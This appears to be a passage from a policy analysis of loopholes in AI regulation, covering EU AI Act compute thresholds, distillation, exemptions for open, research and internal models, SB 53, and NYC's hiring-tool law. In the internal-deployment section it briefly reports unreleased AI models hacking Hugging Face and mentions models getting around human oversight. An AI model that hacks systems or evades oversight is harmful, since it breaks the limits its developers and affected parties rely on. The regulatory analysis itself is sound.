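The EU's list stops developers from avoiding the threshold by training a model in stages and presenting each stage as a new model with its own total. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large initial training run, and everything the developer later does to it belongs to the same model. A developer that starts at 6 × 10^24 and adds 2 × 10^24 and then 3 × 10^24 in later versions crosses the threshold with the last addition.

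A developer that copies a model's weights must count the compute that went into them, but one that copies the model's behaviour by distillation only has to count the compute used to generate the training text. If the text is public, the developer doesn't have to count this compute either, because the Commission reasons that such text may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

Suppose a developer has a teacher with 400 billion parameters that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It has the teacher write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this costs

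2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training the student takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.4 × 10^25, so the student is presumed to be a systemic-risk model. If the developer first publishes the trillion tokens that it kept, it can argue that only the 6 × 10^24 counts, which would put the student below the threshold. The guidelines don't make clear whether it would also have to publish the text it discarded.

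This is only a possible reading, and publishing the data would help competitors, which may hurt the developer more than complying would. But the Commission's reason for the exception applies to text that a developer finds on the internet, not to text that its own model wrote, which it can easily recognise. Limiting the exception to data from other sources would close the loophole.

The error allowed in compute estimates is another weak point. A developer may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the one it reports. A model reported at 9.9 × 10^24 could therefore have taken almost 1.29 × 10^25. The April draft allowed approximations only if they changed the result by less than 5%. A wide margin is reasonable for a forecast before training begins, but much less so afterwards, when the developer has records of how long its chips ran.

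SB 53 is looser than the EU text because it doesn't mention generated data. A developer could leave out the 8 × 10^24 operations in the example above, and the Attorney General would have to argue that generating the data was part of training. It is stricter, though, about which operations count. SB 53 includes "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones, which might tempt a developer to do some of its training with integers.

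### A worked example: one firm modifies another's model

Suppose Firm A trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and sells it in the EU. Firm B, an independent company, trains the model further and sells the result under its own name. The guidelines treat B as the provider of a new model only if B changes the model significantly. The usual test is whether B's modification used more than one third of the original training compute, or about 2.67 × 10^24 FLOP in this case.

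Consider two possible modifications, one of 2.5 × 10^24 and one of 3 × 10^24.

| | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the original compute | 31% | 37.5% |
| More than one third? | No | Yes |
| Total with the original | 1.05 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Total above 10^25? | Yes | Yes |
| What A owes | Ordinary duties for its own model | Ordinary duties for its own model |
| What B owes under the final guidelines | Normally nothing as a model provider | Systemic-risk duties, on the better reading |
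| What B would have owed under the April draft | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |

In the first case, training the finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, but nobody has to assess its systemic risks. A's own model stayed below the threshold, and under the guidelines another firm's training does not count toward A's total. B used too little compute to become a provider. A still has the ordinary duties of documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

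The European Commission anticipated this problem. Under its April draft, a firm would have taken on the systemic-risk duties if its modification brought the total compute, including the original model's, above 10^25 FLOP and it knew, or should have known, how much the original had used. The Commission explained in the draft that otherwise nobody would have assessed the modified model's risks. The final text has no such rule, so the gap is hard to call an oversight, though it is unclear who wanted the change.

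The Commission could still argue against B that crossing 10^25 significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That is the underlying test, and the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion" for it. B would reply that it had relied on the Commission's own published figure.

In the second case, B becomes the provider of the modified model. The guidelines discuss systemic-risk duties only for firms that modify a model already classed as having systemic risk, and A's model wasn't. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes modifiers' duties as limited to documenting their changes, so B might conclude that this is all it has to do. However, Article 51 of the Act applies to any general-purpose model whose cumulative compute exceeds 10^25, and the guidelines tell providers to include the compute behind any weights they reuse. On that reading, B's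 model is at 1.1 × 10^25, so B must notify the Commission within two weeks and carry out the full evaluation and risk mitigation.

The two outcomes differ by 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5% of the total. The gap exists whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a modification using up to one third of that compute can bring the total over the threshold.

B could also make both modifications, one after the other. Together they use 5.5 × 10^24, or 69% of A's original compute, well over a third. But B might compare the second modification with the model as it stood after the first, when its total compute was 1.05 × 10^25. One third of that is 3.5 × 10^24, so neither modification would be large enough. "Original model" most naturally means the one B received from A, and a court would probably add the modifications together. The guidelines don't expressly require this,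 whereas the 15% rule of Pistillo and Villalobos covers modifications made in stages.

It is similarly unclear how much reinforcement learning compute counts. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the guidelines define training compute as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". If B used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, and two thirds of that went into generating attempts, it could argue that only the remaining 10^24 FLOP counts towards the one-third test.

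The 30% margin makes all these comparisons uncertain. If A reports 8 × 10^24, the true figure could be between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25, which puts the one-third cutoff between about 1.9 × 10^24 and 3.5 × 10^24. Both of B's modifications fall inside that range. If B doesn't know A's figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff under the guidelines drops to one third of 10^23, and either modification makes B a provider. This is a sensible precaution because B gains nothing by remaining ignorant.

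Read literally, California's SB 53 can leave a frontier model with no frontier developer. If the compute figures in the first case were ten times larger, A would use 8 × 10^25 and B would add 2.5 × 10^25. The total would exceed 10^26, and SB 53 counts the original run, so the result would clearly be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who trained such a model and "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of computing power, and neither A nor B used that much. B's opponents would answer that the definition refers back to the rule for counting compute, which includes earlier training.

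Under the literal reading, two firms can avoid the law by dividing the training between them. Under the broader reading, a hobbyist who slightly adjusts an open model trained with more than 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer with duties to publish and report. Legislators could avoid both results by adding a minimum size for the modification. The same question probably arises in New York, whose law largely copies California's definitions.

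### How many models are above the lines

Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024 and none above 10^26. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 above 10^25 and could not rule out another 22. Only two of its estimates exceeded 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, much more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The numbers must have risen considerably since. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. An earlier paper, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

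It is not known whether any developer has deliberately stayed below a compute threshold, and public estimates are too rough to settle the question. When Epoch AI tested its estimation method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so the estimate wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

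Some models fall close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% as much training compute as GPT-4, or about 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. But Epoch listed it at 10^25 because it performed better than a predecessor that had used that much. Meta reported slightly less than 10^25 for its video model Movie Gen. But Meta also trained Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25, so it was evidently willing to cross the threshold, and we can infer little about its motives from the Movie Gen figure. An unusual cluster of models just under a threshold would be better evidence of avoidance than any single model. Avoidance is plausible, since chipmakers have designed AI chips to fit under export limits.

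The incentive to stay under the threshold probably differs between firms. A developer competing to have the best model in the world needs far more than 10^25 FLOP and won't stay below that to avoid a risk assessment. A firm planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it by a tenth, lose very little performance and stay out of the systemic-risk class.

### Revenue and cost cutoffs

SB 53's $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a large company can't avoid it by using a small subsidiary. The wording still leaves other cases to test.

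The revenue test does not count investment, so a laboratory that has raised $5 billion but has yet to sell anything could train one of the most powerful models in the world and still be classed as a small developer. Because the test uses the preceding calendar year's revenue, a company that earns $100 million in one year and $3 billion in the next also keeps its lighter duties until the end of the second year, even though its model may spread fastest during that year.

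An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it, but the definition doesn't specify what counts as control. A large technology company that owned 40% of a laboratory and supplied all its chips could argue that its own revenue doesn't count. A developer could also try to report only what it receives from a reseller. If its models bring in $600 million through a cloud company that keeps a quarter, it might report $450 million. The word "gross" weakens the case for doing so, but the amount that counts may depend on which company is the seller.

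Cutoffs based on cost loosen as computing gets cheaper. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, covered a model only if its training also cost over $100 million at average cloud prices, so the same training run could have been covered one year and exempt a few years later. Developers would also have assessed the cost themselves. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the bill counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold, so a developer could have started with a model just below it and kept training.

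### Compute as a first filter

Critics object that a compute threshold rewards developers for getting under it, whether or not this makes their models safer. Pistillo and Villalobos cite this objection but still defend thresholds as a way to pre-select models for closer attention. Some mistakes are acceptable in this kind of filter if it is easy to apply and something else corrects them.

The EU makes that correction by letting developers contest their model's classification and letting the European Commission designate models. The right to contest would be hard to abuse, because the developer bears the burden of proof and must keep meeting its duties while the Commission decides. The Commission also won't exclude a model because of its safeguards, since someone still needs to check that a dangerous model's safeguards are good.

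The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Even without designation, a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, so a very capable distilled model can still qualify despite its low training compute. However, only the compute figures trigger the developer's duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to find such a model without the developer's notice.

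A compute threshold also needs adjusting, and there are arguments for both raising and lowering it. Training runs have grown, so 10^25 now covers many models that are far from the frontier. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to relieve their own companies, according to MLex, a regulatory news service, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio support a revision. But training methods have also become more efficient, so a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it did in 2023, which is a reason to keep the threshold or lower it. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to cover only the handful of leading models, which favours raising the threshold, or every model above a fixed level of danger, which favours lowering it. The Act suggests the first aim, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced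 models.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. An internal note listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to an update.

The three American state laws use the same kind of filter without either correction, so distillation is a more serious weakness in those states than in the EU. If distillation cuts the compute needed by even a factor of 2.5, a student model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP could match an ordinary model trained at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. California could not cover that student model without passing another law.

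## Testing exemptions for open-weight, research and unreleased models

A developer whose model is above a threshold may escape some duties if it publishes the model's weights, uses the model only for research or never releases it. There are good reasons to treat these cases differently, but the developer chooses the licence, describes the purpose and decides who gets access. A reviewer should check how much each exemption depends on the developer's own description.

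### What the EU waives for open models

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The AI Act's exemption is narrower, because it also requires a free and open-source licence. If a general-purpose model qualifies, Articles 53(2) and 54(6) free its developer from three duties:

- keeping technical documentation for regulators, including the training process and test results;
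- writing documentation for firms that build on the model;
- appointing a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere.

The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about either.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the waiver: open models help research and economic growth, and a published model is already fairly transparent. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* emphasises the first. The case is strongest for small developers. Without the waiver, a Canadian university group that gave away a model would have to appoint a representative in Europe and maintain documentation for companies that pay it nothing. It might block European downloads instead.

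The waiver doesn't apply to systemic-risk models, so a frontier developer has the same duties for such a model whether or not it publishes the weights. Publishing them lets outsiders examine the model, but it doesn't show whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and the developer can't recall the copies if it could.

### Does the Llama licence qualify?

Yew and colleagues complained in June 2025 that the EU AI Act doesn't define a free and open-source licence. A month later, the European Commission provided most of a definition in section 4 of its guidelines. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

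To qualify, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. It may require users to credit the developer or share the model on the same terms, and may include proportionate safety restrictions, but it cannot ban commercial use.

The developer must also not monetise the model. Monetisation includes charging businesses while letting academics use the model free, offering it only on a website that carries paid advertisements, and collecting users' personal data, unless this is strictly for security. Optional paid support is acceptable. The weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model must also be public.

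Meta's Llama 3.1 models are a useful test because Meta calls them open source. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. That makes it a general-purpose model well below the systemic-risk threshold, so the waiver could apply.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free access for anyone | No charge, but Meta asks for personal details before a download | Doubtful, unless the details serve only security |
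| Free use | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out need a separate licence, which Meta may refuse | Fails |
| Freedom to modify and redistribute | Allowed, but the names of derived models must begin with "Llama" | Probably passes |
| Public weights, architecture and usage information | Meta has published all of these | Passes |

The licence doesn't qualify, because the Commission's guidelines list restrictions triggered by the number of users among their disqualifying examples. The law firm Slaughter and May reads the guidelines the same way. They make no exception for a clause that affects only a handful of very large companies, as Meta could argue its clause does. A model under a standard licence such as Apache 2.0, which has no such clause, would pass the licence test.

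Meta's terms for Llama 4 go further and withhold the licence from people and companies based in the EU. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid being the provider if it clearly excludes the EU market, and a firm that then puts the model into a product for Europe becomes the provider instead. But Meta's terms still let Europeans use products that contain Llama 4, so the exclusion may not be complete enough to shift the provider's duties to such a firm.

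The Llama 4 restriction is at grade 3 on the five-step evidence scale, behaviour consistent with avoidance. When Meta first announced in 2024 that it would keep such models out of the EU, it blamed unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute with regulators at the time was about privacy law. Staying out of a market is also a legitimate response to its rules.

### Open-washing

*Open-washing* means claiming the benefits of openness while withholding much of what makes a model open. Yew and colleagues give sign-up forms, restrictive licences and missing documentation as examples. They also suggest that a firm could publish a model that is too expensive for almost anyone else to run, or leave out the safety filters that other firms would need in order to use it in Europe.

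The guidelines deal with restrictive licences but leave other gaps. The French consultancy inno3 points out that the Act's definition of open source guarantees neither access to the training data nor the ability to reproduce the model. This weakens the argument that published weights can replace documentation. Regulators would have learned from the waived documents how the developer trained and tested the model, which nobody can work out reliably from the weights. A company can publish the weights with a short page on capabilities and limitations, and withhold its unfavourable test results.

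Lawmakers could fix this by requiring large companies to keep the technical documentation and show it to regulators on request, while still exempting universities, volunteers and small firms. Large companies usually have most of these documents already.

A second gap concerns paid versions. The guidelines let a developer sell a "premium" version alongside a free model. They also count later versions as the same model, so a developer could publish a basic version, train it further in private, sell the improved version and claim that the waiver covers both. This claim should fail, because the Act requires public parameters and the improved version's are secret. The Commission could remove any doubt by stating that the waiver covers only the versions whose weights the developer has published.

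Yew and colleagues also worry that large firms will use free models to undercut competitors or to get unpaid work from outside programmers. That may be a problem for competition law, but it is a poor example of a loophole, because the public gets what the exemption was meant to encourage if the model really is free to use and modify.

There is little evidence that firms are open-washing to avoid the AI Act. Meta's 700-million-user clause first appeared in its Llama 2 licence in 2023, before the Act became law, so Meta is very unlikely to have written it to exploit the waiver. No developer is publicly known to have claimed the waiver with a licence that fails the test. Open-washing in response to the Act is therefore grade 2, because firms have a modest incentive, which is to save paperwork, but there is no sign that they have acted on it.

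### Open weights under the state laws

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models. The law counts a model as deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI legislation). Publishing the weights allows all of this, so a frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases them.

The law does treat open weights differently in one respect. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, but not open weights, since anyone can download those.

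Another clause excludes from catastrophic risk any information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer from its model by pointing out that a free model already gives the same one.

New York defines "deploy" almost the same way, and Illinois follows the same template, so open-weight models probably aren't exempt in those states either.

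### The scientific research exemption

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", for as long as that remains their only purpose. Lawmakers wanted to protect scientific freedom and innovation. Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development until a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Ordinary product development falls under this second exemption.

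Yew and colleagues argue that Article 2(6) doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could claim the exemption by describing product work as science. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, reads the exemption more narrowly, as covering only models built specifically for scientific research and used for nothing else. The preamble also distinguishes scientific from "product-oriented" research and keeps other AI systems, such as ordinary chatbots, within the Act even when researchers use them.

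Pistillo's reading is more convincing, because the word "sole" would mean very little if a firm could also have a product in mind. American courts have taken a similar view of patent law's exemption for experiments. Yew and colleagues note that several defendants tried and failed to use it for activities that increased their revenue.

The boundary between science and product development is still unclear. Pistillo suggests borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which distinguishes the two by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance per year, whereas product research can take place in a full-size factory.

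By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would count as scientific, while a model that helps a company use its chips more efficiently would not. But the analogy has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The particle collider at CERN is enormous and purely scientific, and a basic scientific discovery about how models learn may soon become part of a product.

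Suppose a company trains a large model solely to study mathematical reasoning. The model generates a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and a year later the company's product team uses them to train a commercial model.

The Act fully covers the commercial model, and the compute used to write the solutions counts towards its threshold. However, the company may never have assessed the research model's risks, and it could argue that it had no duty to, because the exemption covers research models "including their output".

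This argument works only if the company had no product in mind when it built the research model. A planning document that mentioned the product would refute the argument, but without one a regulator would struggle to prove what the company intended. Yew and colleagues describe a related tactic, "willful blindness", in which a firm moves work into its research division knowing that some results will probably end up in products. They note that the same team sometimes does both research and product work, and that research-only datasets have been used commercially.

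It would help if a developer claiming the exemption for a large model wrote a short, dated statement of the model's purpose before training begins. The exemption could then end as soon as a product team receives the model, its weights or its output, at which point the developer would have to assess the model. These changes would barely affect a university that never sells anything.

The Act should also be clearer about research systems built around general-purpose models. Article 2(6) refers to AI systems *or* models, and Pistillo leaves open whether a system built only for science can be exempt when the model inside it isn't. A firm could add laboratory software to its commercial model and claim the exemption for the combined system. Lawmakers could state that all duties attached to the model still apply.

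These readings are possible, which puts them at grade 1, and some rise to grade 2 because avoiding the Act is commercially advantageous. No developer is publicly known to have used Article 2(6) to keep a commercial model outside the Act.

California has no general research exemption, but giving a model to a third party doesn't count as deploying it if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Without this exception, a developer would have to publish a transparency report before outside experts could test the model for dangers.

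However, "primary" is a weaker test than "sole". A developer could sell a "preview" to 200 companies, ask them for feedback and say that it hasn't deployed the model. The companies would mostly be using it for their own work, but the law doesn't specify whose purpose matters. The exception should end when testers pay for the model or rely on its output in their business.

### Models that stay inside the company

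Product safety laws usually apply when a product reaches customers, so companies can experiment freely beforehand. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) argues that this approach assumes that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from outside users. Neither assumption holds for a company that uses its newest model to write code, run experiments and build the next model.

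Outsiders may know least about a company's strongest model. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A May 2026 report by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to Pistillo.

Kwon and Casper add that internal models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions, which developers design to comply with any request, and may let a model change the company's code or start training runs. Customers, journalists and independent researchers can find problems in a public model, but only the company can see what its internal models do. Unreleased models were among those that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

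#### What the EU covers

The AI Act applies to an AI *system* once a developer puts it into service in the EU, including for its own use. But the Act applies to a general-purpose *model* only once the developer places the model on the EU market, which normally means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business.

The Act's preamble partly closes a gap that might otherwise leave a company with no duties if it keeps its model to itself. If a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo argues that this covers most internal models, because a model needs software, tools and access to files before it can do much useful work.

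The same paragraph of the preamble also gives the developer its best defence, an exemption for models that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines follow this distinction. Pistillo quotes the guidelines as counting a model used for "internal processes" as placed on the market but leaves out these conditions, which makes the case for coverage look stronger than it is.

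If a model writes most of the code for its developer's next product, the developer could argue that the model isn't essential because human engineers could have written the code, though more slowly. The Commission could answer that the company couldn't have launched the product on time without the model. The Commission's argument gets stronger as companies hand over more of their work to AI, but the meaning of "essential" is still open to dispute. The guidelines should say whether a model used to build the next commercial model counts as essential.

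A simpler way to avoid the Act is to use the model only outside the EU. If an American company lets only its American staff use a model, it hasn't put the model into service in the EU. Pistillo points out that the Act's rule on output used in the EU could still cover the *system* if the company sent research results to its European office, though the company could avoid this by not sending them.

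The EU can't easily regulate what an American company does at home, but it can ask for information when that company wants to sell its next model in Europe. The Code of Practice already requires developers of systemic-risk models to report how they have used each model, including to develop other models. The Commission could also require them to list the unreleased models used to build each new model and summarise any safety tests. As Kwon and Casper explain, signatories must submit the detailed reports only when they place a model on the market, so until then regulators mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

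#### What the states cover

SB 53 applies from the start of training, so a company can become a frontier developer without releasing anything. It owes no transparency report for a model until it deploys that model to a third party. But a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also review its risk assessments and safeguards before using a model "extensively internally".

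Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees, the hours of use or the importance of the work. A company could describe a model as a pilot project for months while its engineers came to depend on it.

The quarterly summaries that large developers send to California's Office of Emergency Services have a similar weakness. They must cover "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, but the clause doesn't expressly require a new assessment each quarter. A company whose framework provides for only one assessment a year could argue that it has nothing to send in the other three quarters.

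Even a summary submitted on time may be out of date. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and gives it new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, although the company considered each change too small to report. The state can't check the company's conclusions because it receives only summaries, not the underlying test results.

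Smaller developers have even fewer duties. A well-funded laboratory with no sales falls below the revenue threshold, so it needs neither a safety framework nor summaries of internal use. If it never releases its model, its main remaining duty is to report critical safety incidents, and the state can't enforce that duty with the law's civil penalty. So the state might learn almost nothing about a very powerful model.

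New York's law will at least help the state find large developers, because they must file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model there and renew it every two years. California has no such register of developers. New York's register will name the companies but not their internal models, so the state still won't know which internal models exist or what they can do.

There is plenty of evidence that companies use unreleased models, but not that they hold models back to avoid these laws. Companies used unreleased models internally before the laws existed, and a careful company should test a model internally before selling it. Delaying a release also costs revenue. Avoidance through internal use is therefore at grade 2.

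The lack of official findings is not very reassuring, though. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers only when these are not enough. A disagreement about an exemption could be settled in these discussions without becoming public.

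Legislators could fix the state laws by defining extensive internal use according to what a model is allowed to do. For example, the laws could require a developer to assess a model before letting it change important code or start training runs without a person approving each action. This would cover the models that could do the most damage inside the company, but not brief experiments. Each quarterly summary could also list every internal model above the compute threshold, with the date of its last assessment and any major changes since. The revenue test shouldn't apply to these duties, because a model's danger inside a company doesn't depend on how much the company sells.

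## Testing self-assessment clauses

A self-assessment clause lets the regulated firm decide whether a duty applies to it, or whether it has met that duty. Lawmakers write such clauses because a firm knows its own product better than any official, and no regulator has the staff to examine every product. But the firm also gains the most from an answer in its own favor. A reviewer should therefore ask who could discover that the firm's answer was wrong, and how.

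### How a provider can leave the EU's high-risk class

The AI Act lists uses that it treats as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and the marking of exams. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a system for a listed use may decide that its system isn't high-risk after all, if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also fit at least one of these descriptions:

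- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a report.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

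A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. The recruitment company described earlier, which scores CVs overnight, therefore couldn't use this exemption.

A tool that writes a short summary of each CV is a harder case. Its provider could call this a preparatory task. But if the summaries describe one applicant as a "proven leader" and mention another's "frequent job changes", the tool is evaluating people, and a busy recruiter may never open the CVs. The provider is the first to decide whether the tool is preparing for an evaluation or making one.

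Under Article 6(4), the provider must write down its assessment before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the assessment to a national authority on request, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. An authority can fine a provider that misclassified a system to circumvent the rules, but a provider that made an honest mistake first gets time to correct it. A plausible written argument therefore helps the provider even if it turns out to be wrong, because it suggests the mistake was honest.

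In *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024), the legal scholar Sandra Wachter blames lobbying by large technology companies and member states for the Act's heavy reliance on self-certification and its weak oversight. Yew and colleagues note that she and other scholars criticize this "self-assessed filter provision". Wachter proposes third-party assessment and external audits, among other remedies. These would also affect providers that accept the high-risk label, who currently certify their own compliance for most listed uses.

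There is a good case for some exemption. Without one, a company selling a tool that finds duplicate applications would have the same duties as a company that ranks the applicants. But an authority may never look at the provider's reasoning.

The database matters because an authority can ask for an assessment only if it knows the system exists. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have abolished registration for these self-exempted systems and kept only the duty to document the decision. Parliament and the Council objected, and the package that took effect in July 2026 appears to keep registration, though a reviewer should check this in the consolidated text.

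Since the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, nobody can yet count how many providers use Article 6(3). New York City has a few years of experience with a similar clause.

### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and employees seeking promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results online and notify candidates. The law doesn't prohibit biased tools. Its drafters expected publicity to push employers towards fairer ones.

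The duties in New York City's AI hiring law apply only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

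Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, so the law applies. The other gives the score 35% and the interview 40%, so the law doesn't apply. Applicants to the second employer get no notice and no audit of the tool, although its score has almost as much influence.

The law covers tools that screen people out at any stage, so it should apply if either employer uses the score alone to choose whom to interview, whatever the later weights are. But an employer that wants to avoid the law will describe its hiring process as a whole. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers can properly consider themselves outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

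If managers actually play that role, the employer is acting lawfully and arguably as the city wanted. But the employer is breaking the law if they approve whatever the software recommends, and an applicant can't tell which is happening.

### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the most careful measurement of how employers responded. The researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students searched each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites for up to 30 minutes, and the researchers then checked the students' findings.

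Among 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The sample leaned more towards professional jobs than the city as a whole, because the researchers drew it at random from a list of 511 employers, many of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The list also included employers the researchers already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the 5% figure. But the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent to applicants later.

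It would be easy to conclude that 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the study doesn't support that. The compliance rate is

employers that posted a required audit ÷ employers that used a covered tool,

and nobody knows the second number. If 20 of the 267 employers with city jobs used covered tools, 14 audits would mean 70% compliance. If 200 did, it would mean 7%. Even the first number is uncertain, since some employers may post audits that the law doesn't require. One posted an audit together with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

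The researchers use the term "null compliance" when an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but can't infer a breach. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the legal consequences depend on which one is true.

| Explanation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
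| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if the tool is covered |
| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | Not as regards the notice, but it must still post the audit |
| It has posted the documents where people can't easily find them | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

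The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some may use no hiring software, while others may have interpreted the law's definition in their own favor. These replies are grade 3 evidence at most on the scale used here. One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, because of the law. This is lawful and protects applicants in the city from a biased tool, but not from biased managers.

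*Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of job seekers, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Employers could no longer avoid the law by adjusting percentages, and an outsider with a copy of the software could tell whether the law applied. Some employers would have to audit a score they barely use, but they could avoid the expense by switching the score off.

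### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

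Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies in the review had already published audits. The 17 potential violations concerned matters such as the audit's quality, the auditor's independence and where the company had posted the results. The review shows that posted audits are often defective, but it can't show how many employers broke the law by posting nothing.

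The department relied mainly on complaints and received hardly any. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline and found that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In one case, the caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if the hotline had worked perfectly, few applicants would know that software had scored them, because an employer that considers itself not covered by the law doesn't have to tell them.

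In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it hadn't been looking for any. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more thorough reviews of audits. Citing limited resources, it declined to search for violations beyond those raised in complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general under a new commissioner, which may change how it treats this law too.

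### Choosing a test the firm will pass

A developer that accepts a duty may still be able to decide what counts as meeting it. It may read an ambiguous commitment in its own favour, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with its safety framework. Or it may follow the commitment exactly but choose a test that is likely to produce the result it wants.

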